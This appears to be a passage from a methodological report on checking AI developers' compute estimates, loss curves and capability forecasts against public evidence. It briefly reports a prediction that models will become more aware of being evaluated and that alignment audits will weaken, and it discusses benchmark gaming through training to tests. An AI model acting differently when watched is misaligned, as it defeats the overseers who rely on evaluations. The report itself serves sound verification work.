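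To see how such errors affect a check, suppose that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. A threefold error in compute then shifts the predicted reducible loss by about 5.6% (a factor of 3^0.05), while a hundredfold increase in compute would cut it by about 21%. On a logarithmic scale, the error equals log 3 / log 100, or about a quarter, of the gain from the hundredfold increase. This fraction is the same for any power law because the exponent cancels. A tenfold error equals half of the gain, and a 31-fold error equals about three-quarters.

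Speculative estimates are good enough to show a trend over many orders of magnitude, but not to judge whether one model fell above or below its developer's curve. Errors that several models share matter less. If an outsider assumes 30% utilisation for all of a developer's runs and actual utilisation is 45%, every estimate is wrong by the same factor and the fitted exponent is still correct.

Epoch AI sometimes uses a third method when it knows little about the hardware or the data. It fits curves of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute is public, then uses them to estimate another model's compute from its scores. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. A verifier who used them to check a developer's chart of scores against compute would have the same problem.

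Even an exact compute figure would not determine how capable a model is. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and model designs typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data was worth 12 times more compute, and the improvement in design was worth 3.7 times more. The two gains were largely independent, so together they were worth roughly 44 times more compute, which is more than the error in a speculative estimate. An outsider who places two companies' models on one compute curve could therefore mistake better data for a faulty forecast, although Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for larger models.

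### How little of the record joins up

To test whether compute predicts capability, an analyst needs measures of both for the same models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) counts how often the public record supplies them. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, and 27 are closed. All the open systems have an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the closed ones do not, including every closed system from 2026. METR's time horizons, by contrast, exist for 26 of the closed systems and none of the open ones. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

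The gaps depend on which companies disclose compute and when they stopped, so they are not random. An analyst who fits a line to the seven complete cases assumes that the secretive companies' models would fall on the same line, but those companies may well use unusual methods. Costa selected the systems for this analysis, so the proportions describe the sample, not the whole industry. One remedy that needs no further disclosure is to measure the time horizons of open models whose compute is already known. This would show how compute and time horizon are related in open models, though closed models might differ.

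Costa also found a problem with the time horizons themselves, because METR revised its test during the period. Seven systems have results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, their scores rose 1.2 times as fast on the new version as on the old, so a doubling of the time horizon on the old test corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new. An analyst who joins the two series without adjustment would see progress speed up when only the test had changed. Seven systems are too few to measure the conversion well. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a one-to-one relationship would require about 31 systems.

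### Replacing compute with a capability score

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to do without compute. An observational scaling law predicts a model's performance on a difficult task from its scores on simpler public benchmarks. Its authors collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, and looked for weighted combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. An S-shaped curve then links these capability scores to the task of interest:

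predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·S + v)))

S stands for the model's three capability scores, and the analyst fits the weights w and the constant v to weaker models.

Within a model family, the general score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line differs between families. Its slope measures how efficiently the developer turns compute into ability. For Meta's Llama 2 models, the score is 0.52x − 0.92, where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. For the Falcon family, it is 0.29x − 0.44. A Falcon model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (x = 3) therefore scores 0.43, which Llama 2 reaches at x = 2.6, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Ruan and colleagues use such conversions to express any model's ability as the compute Llama 2 would have needed to match it, even if the model's own compute is secret.

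The team fitted the curve to weaker models only, then tested the method on GPT-4 using two sets of tasks in which a model has to act over many steps. On the first set, the typical error for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 was about 1.5 percentage points. On the second, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by about 6. Even for models whose compute was known, capability scores predicted performance better than compute did. On questions in Persian, the typical error for stronger models was about 14 points when predicting from compute and about 6 when predicting from capability scores. The team also published its formulas before a further 20 models came out, and the formulas predicted those models' performance well.

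Outsiders can use this method to check a secretive developer's claims about difficult tasks. If the claimed score is far above what the model's simpler scores imply, the developer may have trained for that test, used generous elicitation or let test items leak into the training data. The score may also reflect a real advance that could not have been predicted from older models, so a mismatch does not prove misconduct. The method fails if the simpler benchmarks themselves leaked, or if the models have all reached the maximum score on them, as many now have on the tests that Ruan and colleagues used. It also cannot test a claim that a given amount of compute will produce a given level of ability, because an outsider still needs a compute figure for that.

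### Estimates from reinforcement-learning charts

Compute for reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, because developers seldom separate it from the total. In 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the web version of the study that recovered the slopes of OpenAI's o1 charts, uses only this ratio to calculate how much more reinforcement learning would add to total compute. If the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. In Ord's example for o1 and o3, the same tenfold increase added only about 9% to the total.

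Ord also used the o1 slopes to compare the effects of training compute and test-time compute. Accuracy rose half as fast with training compute, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in test-time compute. A later OpenAI chart made it possible to test this estimate. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance, as the estimate implies. Ord found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, and inferred that GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. That inference is unconfirmed because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning it used for GPT-5.

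Ord's boldest estimate also relies on two earlier analyses, which found that a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, Ord concluded that a gain of that size would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord calls this an educated guess, and small errors in the ratio between the slopes change it a great deal. A ratio of 1.8 instead of 2 would give about 250,000, and a ratio of 2.2 would give about 4 million. The slopes also come from one mathematics exam and two models from 2024 and 2025, and better training methods since then may have changed them.

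## Checking progress curves that developers release

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a curve of pretraining loss over time. Readers can look up each OpenAI model's loss and release date directly, which is enough to measure how fast loss fell but not to explain why. The cause matters because progress from catching up on delayed work will soon end, while progress from AI speeding up its own development might not slow down.

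### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on 22 November 2026, beginning with GPT-3.5. Each model predicted the same text, a private sample of OpenAI's own code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, below 0.80 for current models and about 0.76 for a newer one. A model with loss L gave the correct next token an average probability of e^(−L) (using the geometric mean). This average was therefore about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

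The horizontal axis shows release dates, with no figures for training compute. The curve is therefore not a scaling law, and readers can't tell how much of OpenAI's improvement came from larger training runs and how much came from better methods. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a loss of about 0.876, while o3, released two months later, had a worse loss of about 0.902. Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's lower loss to its larger size. The curve therefore partly reflects which model sizes OpenAI chose to sell, not only how well it could train models.

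Release dates can also distort how fast progress appears. Suppose a developer once took eight months to release a model after training it, and now takes two. Two models that finished training twelve months apart would appear six months apart on the chart, and progress would look twice as fast as it was.

The 13 models also provide fewer than 13 independent measurements. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3 has nearly the same, presumably because all three started from the same base model (the model that pretraining produces, before later training) or from closely related ones. Three such releases provide little more information about pretraining than one would.

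### A prediction that cannot fail

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Pachocki says he expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he does not know what these capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them yet.

As worded, this prediction can't fail, because it names no capability, doesn't define "transformative", and sets no deadline. If a model reached a loss of 0.69 and did nothing remarkable, a defender could reply that nobody had run the right test. New models also regularly gain abilities, so something impressive will probably happen near any given loss value. Pachocki deserves credit for admitting what he doesn't know, but outsiders still can't check his prediction.

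A version of the prediction that could fail might be: "The first OpenAI model with a loss of 0.70 or lower, on the same test set and with the same tokenizer, will have a 50% time horizon at least twice as long as the November 2026 trend projects for its release date." (A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.) Kinniment and colleagues reported that trend, in which time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would more than triple in six months, so a prediction that they would only double in that time could come true even if they were unrelated to loss.

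The rewritten prediction also needs a probability and a date when it expires if no model has reached a loss of 0.70. Even if the prediction came true, better reinforcement learning might be the reason. To test whether the lower loss was responsible, OpenAI could give the same later training to two base models, one with a loss of 0.76 and one with a loss of 0.70, and compare the results.

In the same passage, Pachocki also predicts that models will become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, and that the main current methods of auditing their alignment will work less well. These predictions are more testable because they at least give a direction of change, so a developer who named a test in advance could find them wrong.

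### How sharp the bend is

Cotra, Denain and their co-author Tom Cunningham fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's losses, and the segments meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

The fit reasonably excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, which had no release date. Because it was excluded, the model could be used to test the fitted line. At the fitted rate of 0.156 a year, loss takes about three months to fall from 0.80 to 0.76. If OpenAI disclosed when the models with those two losses finished training, outsiders could check whether the rate held.

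The sevenfold speed-up is less certain than the bend in the trend. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier rate is so small that even a small absolute change in it changes the ratio a lot. If it had been 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the same progress in 2026 would have been a 3.5-fold speed-up.

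A single straight line also fits the earlier period poorly. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within roughly a year of each other, but Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's record therefore looks more like fast progress, a long plateau and then fast progress again. The rate in 2026 is about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though that comparison rests on two rounded numbers. There is stronger evidence that loss barely moved for nearly three years and then fell by about 0.14 within a year.

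### Comparing two companies' curves

Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Plotting it on the same axes as OpenAI's would be a mistake because the companies use different tokenizers and test texts.

The tokenizer problem has an exact solution, which is to measure error per byte instead of per token. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary character of code takes up one. Loss is normally in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. So

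bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.65 and its tokens average 3 bytes. Model A scores 0.80 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.289 bits per byte, and model B scores 0.65 / (3 × 0.693) = 0.313. Model A therefore predicts the text better, even though its loss per token is higher. A predictor can also be used to compress text, and on these figures A could shrink a file of a million bytes to about 36,000 bytes and B to about 39,000.

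Differences between tokenizers are a practical problem for the limits on loss that Pachocki proposes. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any limit applied to both companies. Several OpenAI employees replied that nobody had proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. They are right that this adjustment is easy, since each company can count its own tokens and bytes.

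The different texts are a harder problem, because some code is easier to predict than other code. Models tend to have lower losses on languages that make programmers declare what type of data each variable holds, so a company that writes mostly in such languages would look better on its own code. No formula corrects for this, so to be compared fairly, both companies' models would have to predict the same text.

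oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, but even this needs care. If two companies made the same improvement in bits per byte on the same text, one with 4-byte tokens might report a fall of 0.100 a year and one with 3-byte tokens a fall of 0.075. A safer comparison is between each company's recent slope and its own earlier one, because a constant difference in tokenizers cancels out of that ratio.

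On this comparison, METR's analysts think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One of their reasons, given in Techkoll, is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Part of the contrast between the companies therefore comes from OpenAI's slow progress before 2026.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The bend could be a measurement artifact. For example, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it used 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.94 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a larger improvement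 than it appears.

An uncorrected change of this kind would make the plateau look flatter and the speed-up look larger than they really were, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. To lower its loss from 0.90 to 0.76 without predicting any better, a model would have to split the same text into about 18% more tokens. Outsiders can test this for released models by sending the same file to an old and a new model and comparing the number of tokens billed.

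A small test set is another possible source of error. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, who recovered the slopes of the o1 charts, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, and the arithmetic supports his view if the only problem is random error. Every model predicted the same files, so an unusually difficult file raises all the losses together and largely cancels out in the comparison. If the improvement between models varies from file to file with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average improvement over n files is s/√n. With 100 files and s = 0.05, it is 0.005. A fall of 0.14 would be 28 times that, while the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 would be too small to distinguish from random error.

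Bias is more worrying than random error. If OpenAI began training its models on other parts of its codebase, they would learn the naming habits and common functions used there, and would predict the test files better without becoming better at much else. The way a developer runs the test can also change the result, because a model that sees a whole file predicts its last lines better than one that sees each page separately. According to oaoage, one of Anthropic's objections to using loss as a limit is that such choices can easily shift it. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed either the training data or the test in this way, but nobody could detect such a change from the published curve.

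If the improvement is real, ordinary research may be enough to explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated advances at once, with computing power to spare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition, and gw dates Spud to about March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were also long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw does not regard this explanation as proven, but thinks METR's analysis should have treated it as the leading one.

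A rough calculation shows that the idea is plausible. Under the invented scaling law from earlier, with a loss floor of 0.6 and an exponent of −0.15, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes 66 times more compute, or equivalent improvements in methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate for capability, two years of delayed advances are worth a factor of 36. Doubling the compute brings the total to 72, which is enough to produce the drop without any acceleration of research.

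The required factor depends heavily on the loss floor, which nobody knows. With a floor of 0.5 and the same exponent, the factor is 18 instead of 66. KIberblick notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses, because small improvements near the floor would correspond to large advances.

The remaining explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published four days before the loss curve, tracks how much the company's staff use AI agents, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. Growth in these measures would fit this explanation, but a company can run more experiments without finding better training methods. According to the summary in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki expects that a burst of new training methods, developed partly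 by AI, could come as early as 2027. This suggests that he does not think one had already happened in 2026, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

The weaker acceleration in Anthropic's curve is consistent with AI assistance being the main cause, since both companies use it heavily and would both be expected to speed up. It is also consistent with AI helping both companies somewhat while OpenAI catches up as well. For now, the delayed advances are the better-supported explanation, because they account for both the plateau and the timing of the fall. AI assistance may have contributed, but the curve can be explained without it.

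### Why capability scores did not bend

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sharp bend in loss should also appear in capability indexes. METR found no such bend in Epoch AI's index or in its own METR Capability Index. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also supplied figures for several OpenAI models, which oaoage tabulates with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index.

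| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140.

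Reinforcement learning accounts for most of these differences, but it does not explain the opposite pattern in 2026, when loss fell quickly and the indexes kept to their trends. Comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much the indexes should have risen, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. If the lower loss caused the whole gain and the relationship were linear, the 2026 fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024. The two indexes are not interchangeable, though o1's scores on them differ by less than a point and o3's by about two. Even if only a quarter of GPT-4.5's gain came from lower loss, the fall in 2026 should have added about 14 points a year, leaving none of the observed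 rise to attribute to reinforcement learning.

The assumption that compression and ability are linearly related may be weak. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier work that found a linear relationship overlooked how much programming languages and tasks differ. According to KIberblick, researchers at Google DeepMind showed in January 2026 that a lower loss does not automatically mean a better model.

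Three METR researchers offered another explanation in a note of 5 December. Techkoll describes the note as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the long reasoning they write before an answer. A model that uses them well can score higher even if its base model is no better. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so a score reflects both the quality of the base model and how well the model uses more tokens. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models.

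Suppose an index rises 14 points every year. In one year, better base models contribute 2 points and better use of tokens contributes 12. In the next, base models contribute 10 and the use of tokens contributes 4. The index shows no bend, although pretraining improved five times as fast in the second year. The hypothesis can explain the discrepancy only if progress in using tokens slowed at about the same time as pretraining sped up. This could happen if a company with limited staff and computing power moved both from work on token use to pretraining.

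Evaluators could easily test the hypothesis by giving all the models the same small limit on output tokens, so that long reasoning could not help, and plotting the scores again. If METR's researchers are right, a bend should appear in early 2026. If no bend appears, the fall in loss has improved ability less than Pachocki assumes.

The indexes have started rising faster at other times too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024 and still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's change coincided with the first reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's change came later simply because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, though many people credit coding agents. A sudden acceleration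 in an index is therefore poor evidence of AI-assisted research unless other evidence supports it.

A developer might also report that a new model scored above the trend on a private index. To judge that claim, readers would need to know how far scores usually fall from the trend. If the developer's earlier models typically scored 2 points above or below it, a new score 2 points above would be ordinary, but one 8 points above would need explaining.

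The developer could make its claim checkable by publishing the scores of earlier models, the date it fixed the trend line and how far the new model's score deviated from that line. If it attributed the high score to extra compute, outsiders would also need to know the ratio of the new model's compute to its predecessor's.

### The data that would decide

A few more disclosures would be enough to tell which explanation of OpenAI's curve is right, and the company could make them without publishing its test code or training methods.

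| Extra data | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| Bytes per token on the test set, for each model | Whether tokenizer changes created the plateau or exaggerated the bend |
| Each model's loss on each test file, with the files numbered but not shown | Whether the fall is larger than random error, and whether a few files account for it |
| Compute for each base model as a multiple of GPT-4's, and the date its training ended | How much of the fall came from larger runs, and whether release delays distorted the speed |
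| The date on which each major new method first worked in a small run, and the part that AI agents played in finding it | Whether delayed advances or AI-assisted research produced the better methods |
| Benchmark scores with a fixed allowance of output tokens | Whether the use of tokens hid a bend in capability |

The per-file losses would not rule out the possibility that the training data resembled the test. To rule that out, OpenAI would also have to run its models on a second private text from outside the company.

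The dates of the methods are the most sensitive item, but OpenAI could label the methods "method 1" and "method 2" and give only each one's date and share of the improvement. gw's account would be right if most of the improvement came from methods that already worked in small runs in 2024 and early 2025, and wrong if most came from methods that AI agents found in 2026. Methods that people found in 2026 with some help from agents wouldn't settle the question, because nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without the agents.

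Developers have begun to publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. These figures describe inputs to research, so showing what AI assistance achieved would require matching them with particular improvements in loss. METR saw more detailed evidence in its confidential assessment of Anthropic but could not publish most of the best evidence.

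Of the five items, the compute multiples should come first, because they could make some of the others unnecessary. If the 2026 models used 60 times as much compute as GPT-5.2, larger runs might explain nearly the whole fall, leaving no burst of new methods to attribute to AI. If they used only twice as much, better methods would have to explain most of the fall, and the dates of those methods would become the most important thing for OpenAI to disclose.

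## How accurate capability forecasts have been

A verifier needs to know how large forecast errors usually are to judge a developer's claim that a forecast was accurate. An error of five percentage points is large for a forecast of a standard benchmark score based on slightly smaller models, but small for a forecast of an AI agent's score a year ahead. Developers have published few forecasts that outsiders can check against results, so most evidence about accuracy comes from academic researchers and independent forecasters.

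### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy correlates less strongly with compute than loss does, although both come from the same kind of probabilities. They traced the calculation from loss to accuracy to find where the correlation weakens.

The tester starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. This is the negative of the model's loss on that answer. The tester converts the logarithm back into a probability and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. The model scores one point if the right answer is the most probable of those options, and zero otherwise.

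In an invented example, three models answer the same question, which has four options.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative training compute | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithm of the right answer's probability | −4.6 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Right answer's probability | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong answers' probabilities | 0.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 2.4%, 0.2%, 0.4% | 3%, 0.5%, 0.5% |
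| Right answer's share of the options | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The logarithm of the right answer's probability rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would be easy to forecast. But the medium model also gives much more probability to one of the wrong answers, so the right answer's share of the probability across all the answers falls and then recovers, and so does the score.

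In the team's data, converting log probabilities into probabilities did not weaken rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. The correlation weakened when the calculation included the wrong answers, and weakened again when the tester converted each share of probability into an all-or-nothing mark. Replacing that mark with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, did not restore the correlation, so coarse marking is only part of the problem. This ordering of the measures held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the team checked.

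Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem either. If the right answer has 40% of the probability, the model is marked correct when the three wrong answers have 20% each, but not when one of them has all 60%. The average probability of the wrong answers does not show which case applies to a given question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong answer's probability as well. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The study covers multiple-choice tests and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it does not explain errors in forecasting the performance of agents, which have no list of options to choose from.

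### Fitting benchmark scores directly

Accuracy can still follow a simple formula under the right conditions. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted this one:

−log Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks, and Q is accuracy corrected for guessing. The correction subtracts the score expected from guessing and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so an accuracy of 62.5% gives Q = (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5. If a tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, then Q rises to 0.71 and accuracy to 78%.

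Unlike the similar formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding, this one forecasts the overall score that developers usually advertise.

The team fitted the formula to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all on 20 tokens of text per parameter, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on science questions, and the largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. When a score is low, an error of a few points can be a large share of it. On one coding test, a 1.5-point error was 13% of the score.

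Earlier methods often worked in two stages, forecasting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Krajewski and colleagues compared two versions of this approach with a formula that forecasts accuracy directly from compute. The two-stage versions missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, while the direct formula missed by 1.5. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the first stage, which the second stage amplifies. On one benchmark, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than a more flexible direct formula did, but it forecast the larger models worse.

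The team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing because their scores were too noisy, so the formula, like OpenAI's coding forecast, works only for abilities that the smaller models already have. It also covers only pretraining, with one training method. Most importantly, the extrapolation factor was only 6.7, compared with at least 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast, so the average error of 2 points does not show how accurate the formula would be at the larger factor.

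### How many benchmarks are predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a straight line, after a standard transformation of the loss, on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

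The 39% is the share of tasks with a regular curve, not the share of accurate forecasts, so it does not directly contradict the Apple results. The results also depend on which tasks are studied. Krajewski and colleagues studied 12 popular benchmarks using training data that included code and mathematics. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, only eight of the benchmarks rose more than 10 points above guessing, and they fitted their formula to those eight.

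A developer can choose which benchmark forecasts to publish without disclosing the others. If 39% of benchmarks follow a regular curve, independently of each other, a developer that tries five has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.61⁵). Publishing only that one would make the developer's forecasting look far more reliable than it is. A verifier should ask how many benchmarks the developer tried to forecast.

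A trend that is regular in one setup may also disappear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and showed three whose trends differed. CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. On another task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

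Training data may explain some of this instability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even when the model's size, design or tokenizer changes. If a developer improves its data between the small runs and the large one, its loss forecast could still be accurate, but the benchmark scores it expects at that loss might not be.

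### Forecasting agents a year ahead

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) forecast how well the best agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps, would do in January 2026. The researchers were from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, and the research programme MATS. They based their forecasts on release dates because developers no longer disclosed compute for most leading models. They fitted a straight line from release dates to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and then an S-shaped curve from those ratings to benchmark scores.

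The team had first tried six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each to older models and testing it on newer ones. The method it chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Replacing the rating with a combined benchmark score, as in an observational scaling law, reduced this to 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors might well be larger over a year.

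There are separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, the team gave every model the same simple tools and at most 50 messages per task. For high elicitation, it added the best scores on public leaderboards, where developers use more elaborate setups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one.

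| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% | 81% for high elicitation; no evidence for low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | No evidence |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | No forecast | No evidence |

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives 81% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore 6 points too high, which is within the method's typical error. (One passage in the Apollo paper gives the forecast as 85%, which would make the error 4 points.) Pimpale and colleagues had instead warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method left out the new reasoning models.

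The low-elicitation forecast of 54% is still untested. The 81% score came from the best available setup, so it can't be used to judge that forecast. A fair test would run the best general-purpose models of January 2026 with the team's original tools and message limit. The team published its code, so an outsider could still run this test on any of those models that remain available.

Other forecasters also expected faster progress on this benchmark. In a survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. These errors all concern one benchmark over the same few months, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters generally overestimate progress.

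### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted overall, and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders, who were assessing their own scenario, preferred the lower figures. They published a spreadsheet of every prediction and outcome so that others could regrade the predictions.

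A forecast needs a fixed text because its measured accuracy can depend on which version is graded. The graph of time horizons that accompanied *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published graph, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the authors' model. An outside grader should use the published graph, since readers relied on it, and report the corrected result separately.

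The Apollo forecast for SWE-bench Verified implies a similar pace. Under the team's method, the log-odds of success rise linearly over time. Going from 62% to 87% raises the log-odds by 1.40, and going from 62% to 81% raises them by 0.95, or 68% as much. This conversion is rough because 62% was one agent's score, not the starting point of the fitted curve.

Companies disclose little about compute, which also limited the grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but they could not rule one out.

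Forecasts have not always been too high. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to Cotra's median, but METR had by then moved to a new and harder set of tasks, and the result might have been well above 27 hours on the old set.

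### A blind test on very small models

None of these forecasts addresses sudden jumps, in which a model gains an ability that earlier models lacked. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the timing of such a jump is predictable within a single training run. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Before a model can do this, it usually develops an internal component that reads the previous token. Howe used the appearance of that component as a warning sign that induction would emerge.

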